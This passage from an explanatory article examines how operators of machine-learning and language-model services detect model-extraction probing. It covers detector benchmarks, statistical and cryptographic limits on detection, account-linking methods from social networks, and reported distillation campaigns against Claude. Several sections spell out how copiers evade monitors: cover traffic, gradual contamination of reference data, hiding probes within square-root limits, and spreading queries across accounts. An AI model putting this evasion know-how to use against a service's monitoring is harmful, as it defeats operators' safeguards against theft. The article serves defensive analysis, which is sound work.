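| Distance from the average honest query | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
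| PRADA, adapted to text windows | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 58.2% | 66.3% | 77.8% |

The method in the second row found more windows at a 5% share, but it also flagged one honest window in seven.

PRADA did worse still in its original form, which compares each customer's stream of queries with a bell curve. On the same text it flagged 51.6% of honest streams and 49.0% of attackers' streams, so its alarms did not distinguish attackers from honest customers. SEAT, another detector designed for image services, looks for pairs of similar queries within an account. It flagged 14.3% of honest accounts and 15.0% of attackers.

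MMD's 0.3% false alarm rate applies to windows of 1,500 queries. A service that receives 1.5 million queries a day has 1,000 such windows. If ten of them contain 5% probing, the detector finds about six of the ten and raises about three false alarms, which a small team could handle. But the team would know only that a window was unusual, and would still have to find the 75 probing queries among the 1,500 and work out who sent them.

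### Why the window has to be long

Liu and colleagues varied the window length on five of the pairs. With 100-query windows, the detector found 1.2% of the windows with 5% probing and 4.8% of those with 10%. With 1,500-query windows, it found 74.4% and 93.6%. The false-positive rate never exceeded 1.2%.

The formula explains most of this. The score of honest traffic varies by chance, and this variation is roughly inversely proportional to the window's length, so a window 15 times as long allows a threshold about a fifteenth as high. Since the score grows with the square of the probing share, the smallest share the detector can find falls by a factor of √15, or about 3.9. The detector should therefore perform about as well on 100 queries with a 19% probing share as on 1,500 queries with a 5% share. This is consistent with the measurements, in which the detector found nearly every window with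 a share of 25% or more at all the lengths tested.

Moving the threshold to the 90th percentile of honest comparisons raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6% on the same five pairs, but it also raised false positives from zero to 1.6%.

A lender would get little from such a test. The prober in the earlier example sends nine applications, far too few for a window of their own. In a window of 1,500 applications from all customers, those nine make up 0.6%. They would add about a seventieth as much to the score as a 5% share would, even if they differed from honest applications as much as an encyclopedia article differs from a film review.

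### Topic or purpose?

High detection rates on the fourteen pairs show that the attack queries differed from the honest ones, but it is less clear whether the difference had anything to do with copying. In twelve of the pairs, the attacker sent text derived from Wikipedia, while the customers sent film reviews, news stories, social-media posts or questions. An honest customer who started sending Wikipedia text to a film-review model would set off the same alarm.

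Earlier tests on images had the same design. In *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021), honest users send pictures from the same field as the training data, while attackers send random noise or other pictures, such as ones collected from the web. Mei and colleagues tested the account-aware detector in a similar way, with customers sending images of digits and copiers sending images of clothing. A detector can do well on such tests just by detecting the change of subject.

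Liu and colleagues published results for each pair, which allow a rough check. The table groups the pairs by kind of attack query and gives the detection rate at a 5% share, where the pairs differ most.

| Attack queries | Honest queries | Pairs | Windows with 5% probing detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions inside a template | The same kind of questions without the template | 1 | 100% |
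| Random words from Wikipedia | Reviews, sentence pairs and two sets of questions | 4 | 65% to 91%, average 82.5% |
| Wikipedia text chosen to suit the task | Reviews, news and posts | 4 | 28% to 100%, average 69% |
| Generated medical questions | Medical questions from real chats | 1 | 47% |
| Real sentences from Wikipedia | Reviews, sentence pairs and two sets of questions | 4 | 4% to 53%, average 18% |

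The second and last rows use the same four sets of honest queries, so only the attacker's queries differ. Replacing random words with real sentences lowered average detection from 82.5% to 18%. The two lowest figures, 4% each, came from the two sets of questions, one written by people about Wikipedia articles and the other made up of search-engine queries that researchers later paired with Wikipedia passages. In both cases, the attacker and the customers sent text on similar subjects. Even at a 10% share, the detector found only 61% and 51% of windows in these two pairs, compared with 99% or more in the other twelve.

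Subject matter does not explain all of the detections. Both sides of the medical pair asked about medicine, yet the detector found every window in which the attacker's share was at least 10%. Both sides of the template pair asked reading-comprehension questions, but the detector could identify the attacker by the fixed wording around each question. These are differences of style, and an honest customer who used a template would also produce fixed wording. The fourteen pairs measure how unusual the attacker's text is for the service, which is often but not always related to copying.

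### A test on real conversations

A better test would take both kinds of query from ordinary traffic. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) came close to this by using WildChat, a public log of real conversations with ChatGPT, and treating each internet address as an account. Khilar inserted a campaign of 50 copying accounts, which together sent about 1,640 queries, into each of 24 test weeks. Each copying account sent about as many queries as a typical honest one. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those monitored, a larger share than the 5% and 10% that Liu and colleagues had trouble with.

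Khilar ran the MMD detector alongside a new test, which looks for a group of accounts whose queries concentrate on the same topics more than any group of honest accounts did in past weeks. Khilar set the thresholds for both using whole past weeks, aiming for false alarms in 1% of weeks, and counted a detection only if the alarm sounded with the campaign present and not without it.

| What the copying accounts sent | MMD | Khilar's test |
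|---|---|---|
| Generated maths problems | 60% | 93% |
| Generated programming tasks | 32% | 62% |
| Generated instructions on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Real users' prompts on one narrow subject | 27% | 12% |
| Real users' prompts chosen at random | 1% | 1% |
| Honest weeks flagged | 11.6% | 0.7% |

The last two rows matter most. When the copying accounts sent real users' prompts without selecting a subject, neither detector's detection rate exceeded its nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The MMD detector also flagged 11.6% of honest weeks here, compared with 0.3% of honest windows in the test by Liu and colleagues.

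The honest windows in the earlier test were random draws from the same pool as the reference traffic, so the two could differ only by chance. Real weeks also differ because customers' interests and the number of active accounts change, and a homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems. At MMD's false alarm rate of 11.6% per window, the service with 1,000 windows a day would get about 115 false alarms and six correct ones. Khilar's rates come from only 24 weeks, so the true rate for MMD could be well above or below 11.6%, though it is almost certainly above 0.3%. Even with thresholds adjusted afterwards so that each method flagged exactly 1% of honest weeks, MMD found 58% of the campaigns that used generated maths, compared with 80% for Khilar's test.

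WildChat has its own limits as evidence because its users are people chatting, whereas companies that copy models usually reach them through software, and because a whole office can share one internet address. Khilar also assembled the copying accounts from prompts by different people, so these accounts may look less coherent than a real person's.

Khilar concludes that the new test detects a shift of topic, not extraction. Khilar had designed it expecting generated training data to have a recognisable pattern, with many questions on one subject and few near-repeats, but the results did not support this. Adding several rephrasings of every problem lowered detection only from 88% to 80%, and the test caught campaigns of maths questions written by people more often than generated ones (94% against 79%). It also flagged honest users as often as copiers, raising an alarm in about 80% of the weeks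 in which an honest group ran a published set of maths questions through the model from three or ten accounts, as anyone comparing models might do.

Simpler versions of the idea did worse. Khilar trained a classifier to distinguish data-set questions from chat and applied it to the groups the test had picked out. When the classifier was set to flag 1% of honest weeks, it caught no campaigns, because in every week the accounts whose queries looked most like a data set were honest.

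### Probing in the reference traffic

Everything so far assumes that the reference traffic is honest. Liu and colleagues tested this by adding attack queries to the reference pool, setting the threshold again and repeating the experiment.

| Attack queries in the reference | Honest windows flagged | Windows with 5% probing detected | Windows with 10% probing detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
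| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The odd pattern arises because the score depends only on the size of the difference between the share of probing in the window and the share in the reference. When the shares are equal, the window looks normal, so the detector missed nearly every window with 5% probing once the reference also contained 5%. An honest window differs from that reference by five percentage points, as much as a window with 5% probing differs from a clean reference, and the detector flagged about 60% of the windows in each case. It always caught windows made up entirely of attack queries because they were far enough from every reference.

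At 1%, contamination did no visible harm to honest customers, but at a 5% share it halved detection. An operator would have trouble noticing this, since the alarms would not change. Reaching 5% would take a lot of probing at a large service, but less at a small one or on a part of the service with few customers.

Khilar tested gradual contamination by letting a campaign grow steadily through the eight weeks used to set the thresholds. At full size, the campaign set off the test 12% of the time, compared with 95% when the same campaign arrived suddenly. A longer history does not help much, because a threshold meant to flag 1% of honest weeks sits at the 99th percentile of past scores, so the campaign determines the threshold once contaminated weeks exceed 1% of the history. In 1999, Warrender and colleagues warned of the same danger in programs' system calls. Keeping a frozen reference from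 the earliest weeks raised detection from 12% to 44%, but caused false alarms in 5.2% of honest weeks.

### Reports from a live service

Operators have evidence from real campaigns, which researchers lack. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the volume, structure and focus of the prompts in the three campaigns it described were distinct from normal use. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Real copiers use cover traffic, then, but it did not hide them in these cases. Campaigns that looked more like normal use may have gone unnoticed.

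In October 2026 Anthropic reported much better results, with tens of thousands of accounts banned, a fall of about 90% to 99% in the data that copiers obtained, and a false-positive rate below 0.1% (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, The Straits Times). Anthropic did not say whether this is 0.1% of queries, accounts or something else. Its estimate of what copiers obtained can include only the copying it knows about.

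These figures also don't test whether a window of ordinary-looking queries can reveal a copier. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, the new classifier blocks attempts to extract the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which copiers value more than the answers themselves. Such attempts are unusual, and Anthropic can look for them directly. A copier who collects only the final answers to ordinary questions makes no such attempt for the classifier to detect.

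### What it costs to look ordinary

Attackers who know about these detectors can choose more ordinary queries, and a detector's usefulness depends heavily on how much they lose by doing so. Liu and colleagues tested this on one of the film-review pairs, using two ways of selecting queries closer to honest traffic. At a 5% share, detection fell from 84% to 70% with one method and 78% with the other, but it stayed at 100% at shares of 10% and above. The copy's accuracy fell from 76.4% to 67.4% and 67.1%, respectively. Guessing gets about half of the reviews right, so the attacker lost roughly a third of the copy's advantage over guessing.

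That attacker used Wikipedia text. An attacker with a collection of film reviews would send queries more like the customers' and, if Atli and colleagues are right, would probably also get a better copy.

Khilar measured how much campaigns gained from querying a chat service. Each campaign collected 3,000 prompts with their answers. Khilar trained a small language model on them and counted how many more school maths problems it could solve than before training, when it solved 3.5%. The table shows these gains beside weekly detection rates from 17 later weeks that were not used to design the detectors. It includes both the original test and a revised one. The revised test compares the direction in which each account's queries depart from normal topics and ignores how far they depart, because cover traffic shrinks the departure without changing its direction.

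| Prompts in the campaign | Original test | Revised test | Gain in maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from a maths data set | 86% | 100% | 10.4 points |
| Half maths data set, half real chat | 0% | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Real chat only, half of it about maths | 0% | 4% | 2.2 points |

Both tests flagged just under 2% of honest weeks. Cover traffic always evaded the original test and evaded the revised one about half the time, but it reduced the attacker's gain by about a quarter. Sending only real users' prompts evaded both tests but reduced the gain by almost four fifths. Khilar also had a language model rewrite maths problems in the style of real users. A classifier could still tell most of the rewritten problems from real messages, and only 7.9% passed. A campaign built from the rewrites that best matched real messages escaped every detector and gained 4.4 points, the largest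 gain of any campaign that escaped them all.

These figures come from one small model, two training runs and one set of 400 problems, so a gain of 4.4 points amounts to about 18 more problems solved. They also depend on what the copier's model can already do. When Khilar used a stronger model with some skill in maths already, it gained 9.8 points from the first 100 prompts and no more from 900, and replacing half of the prompts with ordinary chat did not measurably reduce the gain. A company with a good model of its own may need only a few answers and lose nothing by disguising its requests.

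How much a prober loses by making its queries look realistic also depends on how much it can learn from ordinary queries. Most chat messages are no use for learning school maths, so each one sent as cover is wasted. Ordinary queries to an image classifier are pictures of the things it classifies, which makes them the best training data a copier could have. The lender's form is similar. A believable application gives the prober as much information about the income cutoff as an odd one, and a real borrower might send any of the applications in the earlier log, which have incomes between 30,000 and 40,000. This prober loses nothing by looking realistic, so the lender cannot rely on the need for disguise to deter probing or spoil its results.

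## Is there a limit that no detector can pass?

Someone probing the lender loses nothing by sending only believable applications. A better detector would help only if their sequence still differed from an honest one, and two results limit what any detector can find. The first, from statistics, is that no rule can separate honest and probing sequences well if both kinds of customer produce the same sequences with almost the same probabilities. The second, from cryptography, is that even when the two kinds of sequence differ greatly, there may be no computer program that can tell them apart in a reasonable time.

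### The largest possible gap between detection and false alarms

However elaborate a detector is, it sorts the possible sequences into those that raise an alarm and those that do not. Suppose that an honest customer produces the sequence s with probability P(s) and a prober with probability Q(s). The detection rate d is the sum of Q(s) over all sequences that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate f is the sum of P(s) over the same sequences. Each sequence that raises an alarm therefore adds Q(s) − P(s) to the gap between d and f. The gap is largest if the detector raises an alarm on exactly those sequences that are more probable from a prober. Its size is then the total variation distance (TV):

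TV = ½ Σ |Q(s) − P(s)|

The half is there because P and Q each add up to 1, so the sequences that probers produce more often and those they produce less often contribute equally to the sum. Every detector therefore obeys

d − f ≤ TV

The distance is 0 if honest customers and probers produce every sequence equally often, and 1 if no sequence could come from both.

In the example of Wald's test, near-repeats made up 5% of honest queries and 30% of probing queries. If the lender records nothing else, TV is 0.25 for a single query and 0.63 for seven independent queries, as many as the prober's halving steps. No rule based on those seven queries can have a wider gap than 0.63 between the share of probers it flags and the share of honest customers it flags. Flagging every account with two or more near-repeats reaches this limit, catching 67% of probers and 4.4% of honest customers. The lender still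 could not use this rule, because with ten probing accounts among 10,000, it would flag about 440 honest customers to catch seven probers.

Longer sequences increase the distance between the two distributions. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) applies the bound to distinguishing text written by language models from text written by people. If TV for a single text is 0.1, even the best detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one only about 60% of the time. But TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of texts increases, so a detector that fails on one post could succeed on a whole social-media account. The number of texts required grows with the inverse square of the single-text TV. This assumes that the texts are independent and all by the same author.

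The lender can't count on a long sequence, because the prober stops when the search is finished. The table shows what happens as the prober's rate of near-repeats approaches the 5% rate of honest applicants. The last column uses Wald's formula with the same error rates as before.

| Near-repeats among the prober's queries | Largest possible d − f after seven queries | Average number of queries before the test ends |
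|---|---|---|
| 30% | 63 points | about 21 |
| 10% | 22 points | about 330 |
| 6% | 5 points | about 6,800 |

The excess over the honest rate falls from 25 percentage points to five and then to one. The wait grows roughly with the inverse square of that excess, so each step multiplies it by 16 to 21. Khilar likewise concludes that imitation in language-model services multiplies the time the operator has to watch, but does not make a campaign undetectable as long as some difference remains. The lender has only nine queries to examine, whereas an AI company may have months to watch a customer.

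These waits apply to a lender that records only near-repeats. Suppose it also records whether each decision differs from the previous one, and that decisions differ for 50% of the prober's queries and 20% of honest ones, independently of the near-repeats. The lender would then need about 30 queries on average, instead of 6,800, to catch a prober who still searches by halving but varies the other answers until only 6% of applications are near-repeats. That is still too many to catch a search that takes nine queries. Recording more can never reduce the total variation distance, so a prober has to disguise every kind of evidence that the lender uses.

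### Honest customers who behave like probers

Some honest customers may behave exactly as probers do. Khilar proves a limit on detection in this case for groups of accounts, and the argument also works for a single account. Suppose 0.5% of honest applicants raise and lower their declared income just as the prober does, perhaps to find out how much they could borrow. A detector that catches a share d of probers must flag the same share of these applicants, because it cannot tell them apart. The false-positive rate is then at least 0.005 × d. If the lender tolerates a rate of 0.1%, it can catch at most 20% of probers, no matter how long it watches or how good its model is.

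The 0.5% is an assumption, and the limit depends heavily on it. At 0.1% the limit disappears, and at 5% the lender could catch no more than 2% of probers. To do better, the lender would need evidence that distinguishes probers from these applicants.

For language models, the hardest case is a relay, which forwards real people's requests to the model and can keep the answers as training data. According to Khilar, Anthropic described one that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or about six a day from each. If each account's requests, taken together, look like those of an honest customer, the total variation distance (TV) is zero and no test of the queries alone can work. Khilar did not simulate a relay, and a real one might be easier to spot, for instance because it mixes several people's conversations in one account.

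### How many probes can hide in a given amount of traffic?

A prober can also dilute the near-repeats with cover traffic, meaning queries that look honest. If a share r of all queries is probing, near-repeats make up 5% + 25% × r of the total. The 10% in the table above corresponds to one probing query in five, and the 6% to one in 25.

| Share of queries that are probing | Queries before the test ends | Probing queries among them |
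|---|---|---|
| All | 21 | 21 |
| One in 5 | 330 | 66 |
| One in 25 | 6,800 | 270 |

With the heaviest cover traffic, the prober gets 13 times as many probing queries through as with none, but has to send more than 300 times as many queries in total.

A detector that counts near-repeats in a window of queries illustrates the limit. A window of 10,000 honest queries contains 500 near-repeats on average, and chance typically moves that number by about 22 either way. If 100 of the queries are probing, they add 25 near-repeats. In a window of 1,000,000 queries, the chance variation is about 218, and 1,000 probing queries add 250 near-repeats. The probing adds about 1.15 times the chance variation in both windows, so it is equally hard to detect, although it makes up 1% of the first window and only 0.1% of the second. A test that flags 1% of honest windows would catch the probing about 12% of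 the time in either case. If probing had also made up 1% of the larger window, it would have added more than 11 times the chance variation, and the test would have caught it almost every time.

The same relation holds for other kinds of evidence. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that an honest and a probing query are of type x. The expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the quantity that Wald's test adds up, is for n queries and a small share r approximately

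evidence ≈ ½ · n · r² · C, where C = Σ (Q(x) − P(x))² / P(x)

To a first approximation, the terms proportional to r cancel, because probing makes some types of query more common and others rarer by the same total amount. The evidence is proportional to k²/n, where k = r·n is the number of probing queries. For the evidence to stay constant as n grows, k can grow only in proportion to the square root of n. The MMD detector's gains from longer windows followed the same rule.

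This square-root law comes from research on hidden messages. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) studied a sender who transmits by radio while a listener tries to tell whether anyone is transmitting. They proved that in n uses of the channel the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while keeping the listener's test as close to guesswork as the sender likes. If the sender tries to transmit more than that as n grows, either the listener almost certainly detects the signal or the receiver can't decode it without errors. Steganography, which hides messages inside ordinary pictures and other files, has a law of the same form. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) explains that a picture four times as large can hide a message only twice as long at the same risk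 of detection. Bash and colleagues attribute both laws to the evidence growing with the square of the disturbance.

Khilar applied the law to the chat log described earlier, in which about 1.5% of honest messages were about maths. Over twelve weeks and about 19,700 messages, a copier could add only about 51 maths questions to the roughly 290 that honest users would have sent. This limit assumes an ideal monitor that knows which accounts to watch and how often honest users ask about maths. Real detectors do far worse. Half the messages in Khilar's least detectable campaign were maths questions, and by the formula an ideal monitor could notice the campaign after three or four messages. The revised test caught the campaign in 4% of weeks, because the test had to find the accounts first.

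### What the cover traffic costs

The square-root law also makes hiding expensive. Sending twice as many probing queries at the same risk of detection takes four times as much traffic. At the $173 per 10,000 queries that researchers paid for GPT-5.4 mini, hiding 100 probing queries among 10,000 costs $1.73 per probing query, and hiding 1,000 among a million costs $17.30 each.

By the same rule, the lender's prober would need about 80 applications to hide nine probes, which is too many to file in one name without attracting attention. But the prober has to supply this cover itself only if the detector judges each account separately. If the lender pools all its applications in one window, honest customers' applications provide the cover, and the number of probes that can hide grows with the square root of the lender's application volume.

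### When the square-root law fails

The proofs assume that honest queries, or moments of radio noise, are independent of one another, that the detector has an exact description of honest traffic, and that everything a prober sends could have come from an honest customer. A single query that honest customers never send is enough to give the prober away, just as a radio listener with no noise on the line would hear even the faintest signal.

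*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the law still holds when the listener has all the side information that could physically be available, such as the timing and the public parts of the transmission. So the sender can always hide something. The proof leaves out lasting uncertainty about the strength of the background noise, which changes the result in the sender's favour.

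Suppose the honest share of near-repeats at the lender drifts between 4% and 6% from week to week for ordinary reasons, such as a change to the form. In a week when it would have been 5%, a prober can add one percentage point, and the total of 6% still looks normal. With cover traffic as above, this means one query in 25 can be a probe, which is 400 in a week of 10,000 queries and 40,000 in a week of a million. The number of probes that can be hidden now grows in proportion to the traffic, so a longer window within that week doesn't help the lender. The lender might notice only that the average over many weeks had risen.

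Several studies of covert communication describe conditions under which a sender can beat the square-root law. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) reports that when noise power changes randomly, even within known bounds, a sender can hide an amount of information proportional to n, because the listener has no constant baseline for comparison. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) lists this uncertainty among the known ways to beat the law, along with a friendly third party who adds noise. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) recommends taking the law "with a pinch of salt" because some realistic models allow hidden messages to grow in proportion to the traffic.

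Honest traffic to language models drifts. Khilar measured how strongly ordinary accounts moved together in their choice of topics, relative to chance. The ratio was 1.14 in one period of the chat log and 2.22 in a later one, so a threshold set on the earlier period would have had the wrong baseline for the later one.

Probing is also harder to detect when the lender doesn't know when it will happen. *Hiding Information in Noise* points out that a listener who doesn't know when a message might come has to monitor a much longer period than the message takes. If the lender tests each of 52 weeks and wants a false alarm in at most 1% of years, it can allow a false alarm rate of only about 0.02% per week. The test that caught 12% of the windows with 100 hidden probes would then catch less than 1%.

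A prober who knows the distribution of honest queries exactly and can reproduce it leaves no trace. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field, notes that perfect hiding requires such knowledge, which nobody has for digital pictures. The lender's prober doesn't know exactly how honest customers apply either, and its threshold search needs particular incomes at particular times, which limits how well it can imitate them.

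### Differences that no program can find in time

Total variation distance measures how well the best possible rule could do, but that rule may be impractical to run. Encryption relies on this. A long message has at most 2¹²⁸ possible encryptions under a 128-bit key, a tiny fraction of all strings of that length. Encrypted messages are therefore statistically very far from random strings, but trying every key to detect the difference would take far longer than anyone could wait.

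Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, asked whether someone could learn from queries without revealing what they are after to an observer who sees every query and answer. Their example is a biologist who wants to find out which molecules bind to a protein, in a laboratory where anyone can watch the experiments. As far as they knew, with any existing method of learning a function from chosen queries, an observer could also learn the function just by watching.

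Their definition of covert learning has two conditions. First, the learner must end up with a copy almost as accurate as the best one of the chosen type. Second, an efficient program given only random inputs and their answers must be able to generate fake records of queries and answers that no efficient observer could distinguish from the real ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The observer then gains nothing from the record beyond what random examples would provide. This guarantee holds even if the observer has other information about the function, which matters here because a company knows its own model.

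Canetti and Karchmer proved that covert learning is possible for small decision trees, the type of model that Tramèr and colleagues copied from BigML. Their theorem covers trees that give a yes-or-no answer to n yes-or-no inputs and whose size grows no faster than a polynomial in n. It relies on a standard cryptographic assumption about a problem called learning parity with noise, which is to find a secret set of positions in a string of zeros and ones. For each of many random strings, the solver is told whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but a fixed share of these answers is wrong. Routine algebra would find the positions if every answer were correct, but cryptographers assume that the errors make the problem infeasible for long strings. The theorem needs a strong version of this assumption, in which even programs that run for much longer than polynomial time fail.

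If honest customers send uniformly random inputs, an efficient detector that flagged 1% of them and 50% of covert learners would distinguish the two kinds of record, which the theorem rules out. The detection rate of any efficient detector can exceed its false-positive rate on these customers only by an amount that shrinks towards zero faster than any fixed power of 1/n. So, unless the assumption about the puzzle is false, no efficient detector that uses only queries and answers can both admit these honest customers and stop the copying of models that a small decision tree can compute.

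Karchmer developed the link between covert learning and model stealing in 2023. Anand, Caro and colleagues (2025) explain in *Covert Quantum Learning* that covert learning algorithms can fool polynomial-time detectors meant to prevent theft. Canetti and Karchmer had already cited PRADA as an example of the monitoring whose value their work puts in doubt.

The operator wouldn't necessarily be better off if the assumption failed. Anand and colleagues note that if random examples were enough to learn the function, the learner could send random queries. In this setting, those would be identical to honest customers' queries, so no detector could tell them apart.

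### What the theorem leaves out

The result depends heavily on the assumption that honest customers send uniformly random inputs. Few real services receive such inputs, and the lender doesn't. A covert learner's applications would look like ten fields filled in at random, with incomes and housing costs that made no sense together, and a simple check for implausible forms would reject most of them. The theorem would be a concern for the lender only if someone extended it to queries distributed like real loan applications.

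The theorem also describes only what happens as n grows, so it doesn't cover a form with ten fields. It guarantees that the number of queries stays within a polynomial, but that could still be many more than an open attack would use or a lender would accept. Anand and colleagues write that covert learning has seen little progress in new algorithms, perhaps because it has to rely on assumptions of this kind and its definition is so demanding.

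Finally, the observer in the theorem sees only queries and answers. The lender also sees the applicant's name, the bank account, the device and the time of each application, and an AI company sees the card used to pay for the queries. The proof does not rule out a detector that uses those records, or an operator who sets a price that makes a polynomial number of queries too expensive to send.

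## What happens when probing is spread over many accounts?

The covert-learning theorem leaves out payment cards, devices and the times of queries. These matter most when a prober uses many accounts, because most of the detectors described so far judge one account at a time. In the worked example of Wald's test, the alarm threshold was 990 and each near-repeat multiplied the ratio by six. Three near-repeats raise the ratio to only 216, so an account that sends three queries can't trigger an alarm. A prober with 700 such accounts could send 2,100 queries, a hundred times as many as the test needs on average to catch a single account.

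The image detector by Chen and colleagues has the same gap because it needs 50 queries from an account before it can raise an alarm. An attacker who divided 14,720 queries among 295 accounts would set off no alarms.

An operator can compare each query with earlier queries from all customers, as Blacklight does with images. This works if the probing queries are near-copies of each other, but not against someone who collects answers to thousands of different questions. The operator can instead find the accounts that belong together and add up the evidence over the whole group.

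### Why the link between accounts matters

Suppose one prober runs 50 of a lender's 10,000 accounts, and each probing query carries as much evidence as in the example of Wald's test. If the lender knew which 50 accounts to examine together, it would need about 21 queries from the whole group, or less than one per account on average.

If the lender doesn't know which accounts belong together, it has to search for the group. There are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 accounts from 10,000, so some honest groups will look suspicious by chance. A simple test that allows for every possible group needs about 20 queries from each of the 50 accounts, which is hardly better than judging each account alone. A shared card or simultaneous activity helps because it rules out nearly all of these groups before the lender looks at the accounts' queries.

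### Lockstep on Facebook

The best-tested methods for linking accounts come from social networks, where sellers of fake popularity run many accounts at once. On Facebook, these accounts Like the Pages of paying clients. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a program that Facebook used to find them. It flags a group if at least n users have all Liked the same m Pages and if, for each Page, their Likes fall within a time window of fixed length. Each Page has its own window, so the program can still flag a group that moves from one client to the next over several months. A looser version lets each user miss some of the Pages.

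An exact search for all such groups would take far too long, so the program starts from randomly chosen Likes and collects other users who Liked the same Page at about the same time. It then shifts the time windows and swaps Pages to cover more of the group's Likes, and repeats this until nothing changes.

The rule also restricts sellers who know about it. Suppose the limits are 20 users, five Pages and one week (Facebook keeps the real limits secret), and a seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages to promote. Without a detector, the accounts could produce 100,000 Likes at once. With the detector, all 1,000 accounts can Like the first four Pages, but only 19 can Like each of the other 96, which makes 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes. After that, each Page can gain at most 19 more Likes a week. This assumes the seller fills one Page after another. A cleverer arrangement might produce more,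 but finding the best one is a graph theory problem that has been open since 1951.

Beutel and colleagues ran the program on up to 10.4 billion Likes. Investigators examined 22 randomly selected groups that it caught in February 2013 and found that all 22 were fraudulent. The sample is small, so a true share of about 87% would still be consistent with this result. Only five of the groups used fake accounts. In 13 others, malicious browser extensions Liked Pages from real people's accounts, and the remaining four involved other malware, stolen passwords or tricking the users. Identity checks would not have caught the hijacked accounts, since their owners were genuine.

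### From matching actions to clusters

CopyCatch handles only actions that a user can perform once. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes SynchroTrap, a system that also handles repeated actions, such as logging in or uploading photos. It records each action as a user, a time and an object, which may be a Page or the network address the user came from. Two users' actions match if they involve the same object and happen within, say, an hour of each other.

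SynchroTrap then calculates the similarity of each pair of accounts over a period such as a week. It divides the number of matched actions by the total number of actions, counting each match once. If one account logged in ten times and another twelve times, and eight of each account's logins matched, their similarity would be 8/(10 + 12 − 8), or 57%. The system links every pair whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Accounts connected by a chain of links form a cluster, and Facebook's security team acted only on clusters of more than about 200 accounts.

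Cao and colleagues suggest that malicious accounts act together for financial reasons. An attacker runs many accounts from a limited number of rented or hijacked machines, and clients who buy followers want them by a deadline.

The table shows what SynchroTrap found on Facebook and Instagram in August 2013. Security specialists estimated the last column by inspecting random samples.

| Action | Campaigns | Accounts | Share of accounts confirmed as malicious |
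|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Pages | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |

Facebook's other detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught for Page Likes, Instagram follows and logins. If 1% of the accounts it caught for Page Likes were honest, SynchroTrap wrongly flagged about 7,300 people in a month, or roughly one for every 80,000 of Facebook's 600 million daily users. That is far below the false-positive rates of the detectors for machine-learning services, partly because SynchroTrap ignores small groups. Nobody knows how many coordinated accounts it missed.

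Attackers can spread their actions over more time or more addresses. Cao and colleagues proved an upper limit on how many accounts could then share one address undetected. For a week divided into hours, their formula gives a 50-digit number, so it offers no practical protection. The true limit is lower, but calculating it is another open problem. Cost is a more realistic constraint, since spreading out requires more machines and delays income.

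Accounts with the same operator may also resemble each other in ways other than timing. Wang, Konolige and colleagues (2013), in *You are How You Click*, compared users' click sequences on Renren, a Chinese social network. They linked users with similar sequences in a graph and divided it into clusters. They reported very high accuracy on records from 16,000 users already known to be real or fake, and also tested a prototype on data at Renren and LinkedIn. Cao and colleagues decided against this approach for Facebook because it compares all the clicks of every pair of users and needs accounts that people have already labelled as fake.

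*Catching Synchronized Behaviors in Large Networks* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2016) requires less information than earlier work. It uses only who is connected to whom, so it can expose bought followers on Twitter without timestamps. *Clickstream user behavior models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) extended click analysis to 100,000 users of another network, Whisper, and found behaviour that the company had not expected.

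Khilar's test on chat logs applies the same idea to language models, with topics in place of Pages. Its weakness is that someone copying a model can ask about almost anything, whereas buyers of Likes have to name the Page they want promoted.

### Nine accounts at the lender

Suppose the lender's prober files the nine applications from nine accounts, 20 seconds apart. Any two of them agree on nine of the ten answers, but so many strangers do too that a shared memory alone would be useless. If the lender receives 10,000 applications a month, spread evenly, and compares only those filed within an hour of each other, however, each application has about 28 others to match. The chance that an honest one matches by accident falls from 76%, as in the earlier example, to 0.4%, and a group of nine would stand out. (Facebook's minimum of 200 accounts would discard it.)

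A prober who files one application a week needs two months to finish. To detect the probing, the lender would have to compare applications filed a week apart, and about half of its honest applicants would then match a stranger's application.

Using nine accounts also means using nine identities. If the lender verifies ages and addresses, nine different people will usually differ in at least two of the ten fields, age and postcode, so the prober can't be sure which change altered the decision. Identity checks make a threshold search less precise as well as more expensive. An AI company lacks this advantage because a language model's answer does not normally depend on the customer's age or postcode.

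### The campaigns of February 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on them. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so the companies reached it through commercial proxy services that resell access and replace each banned account with a new one.

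| Company | Exchanges | What its prompts sought | Evidence that Anthropic names |
|---|---|---|---|
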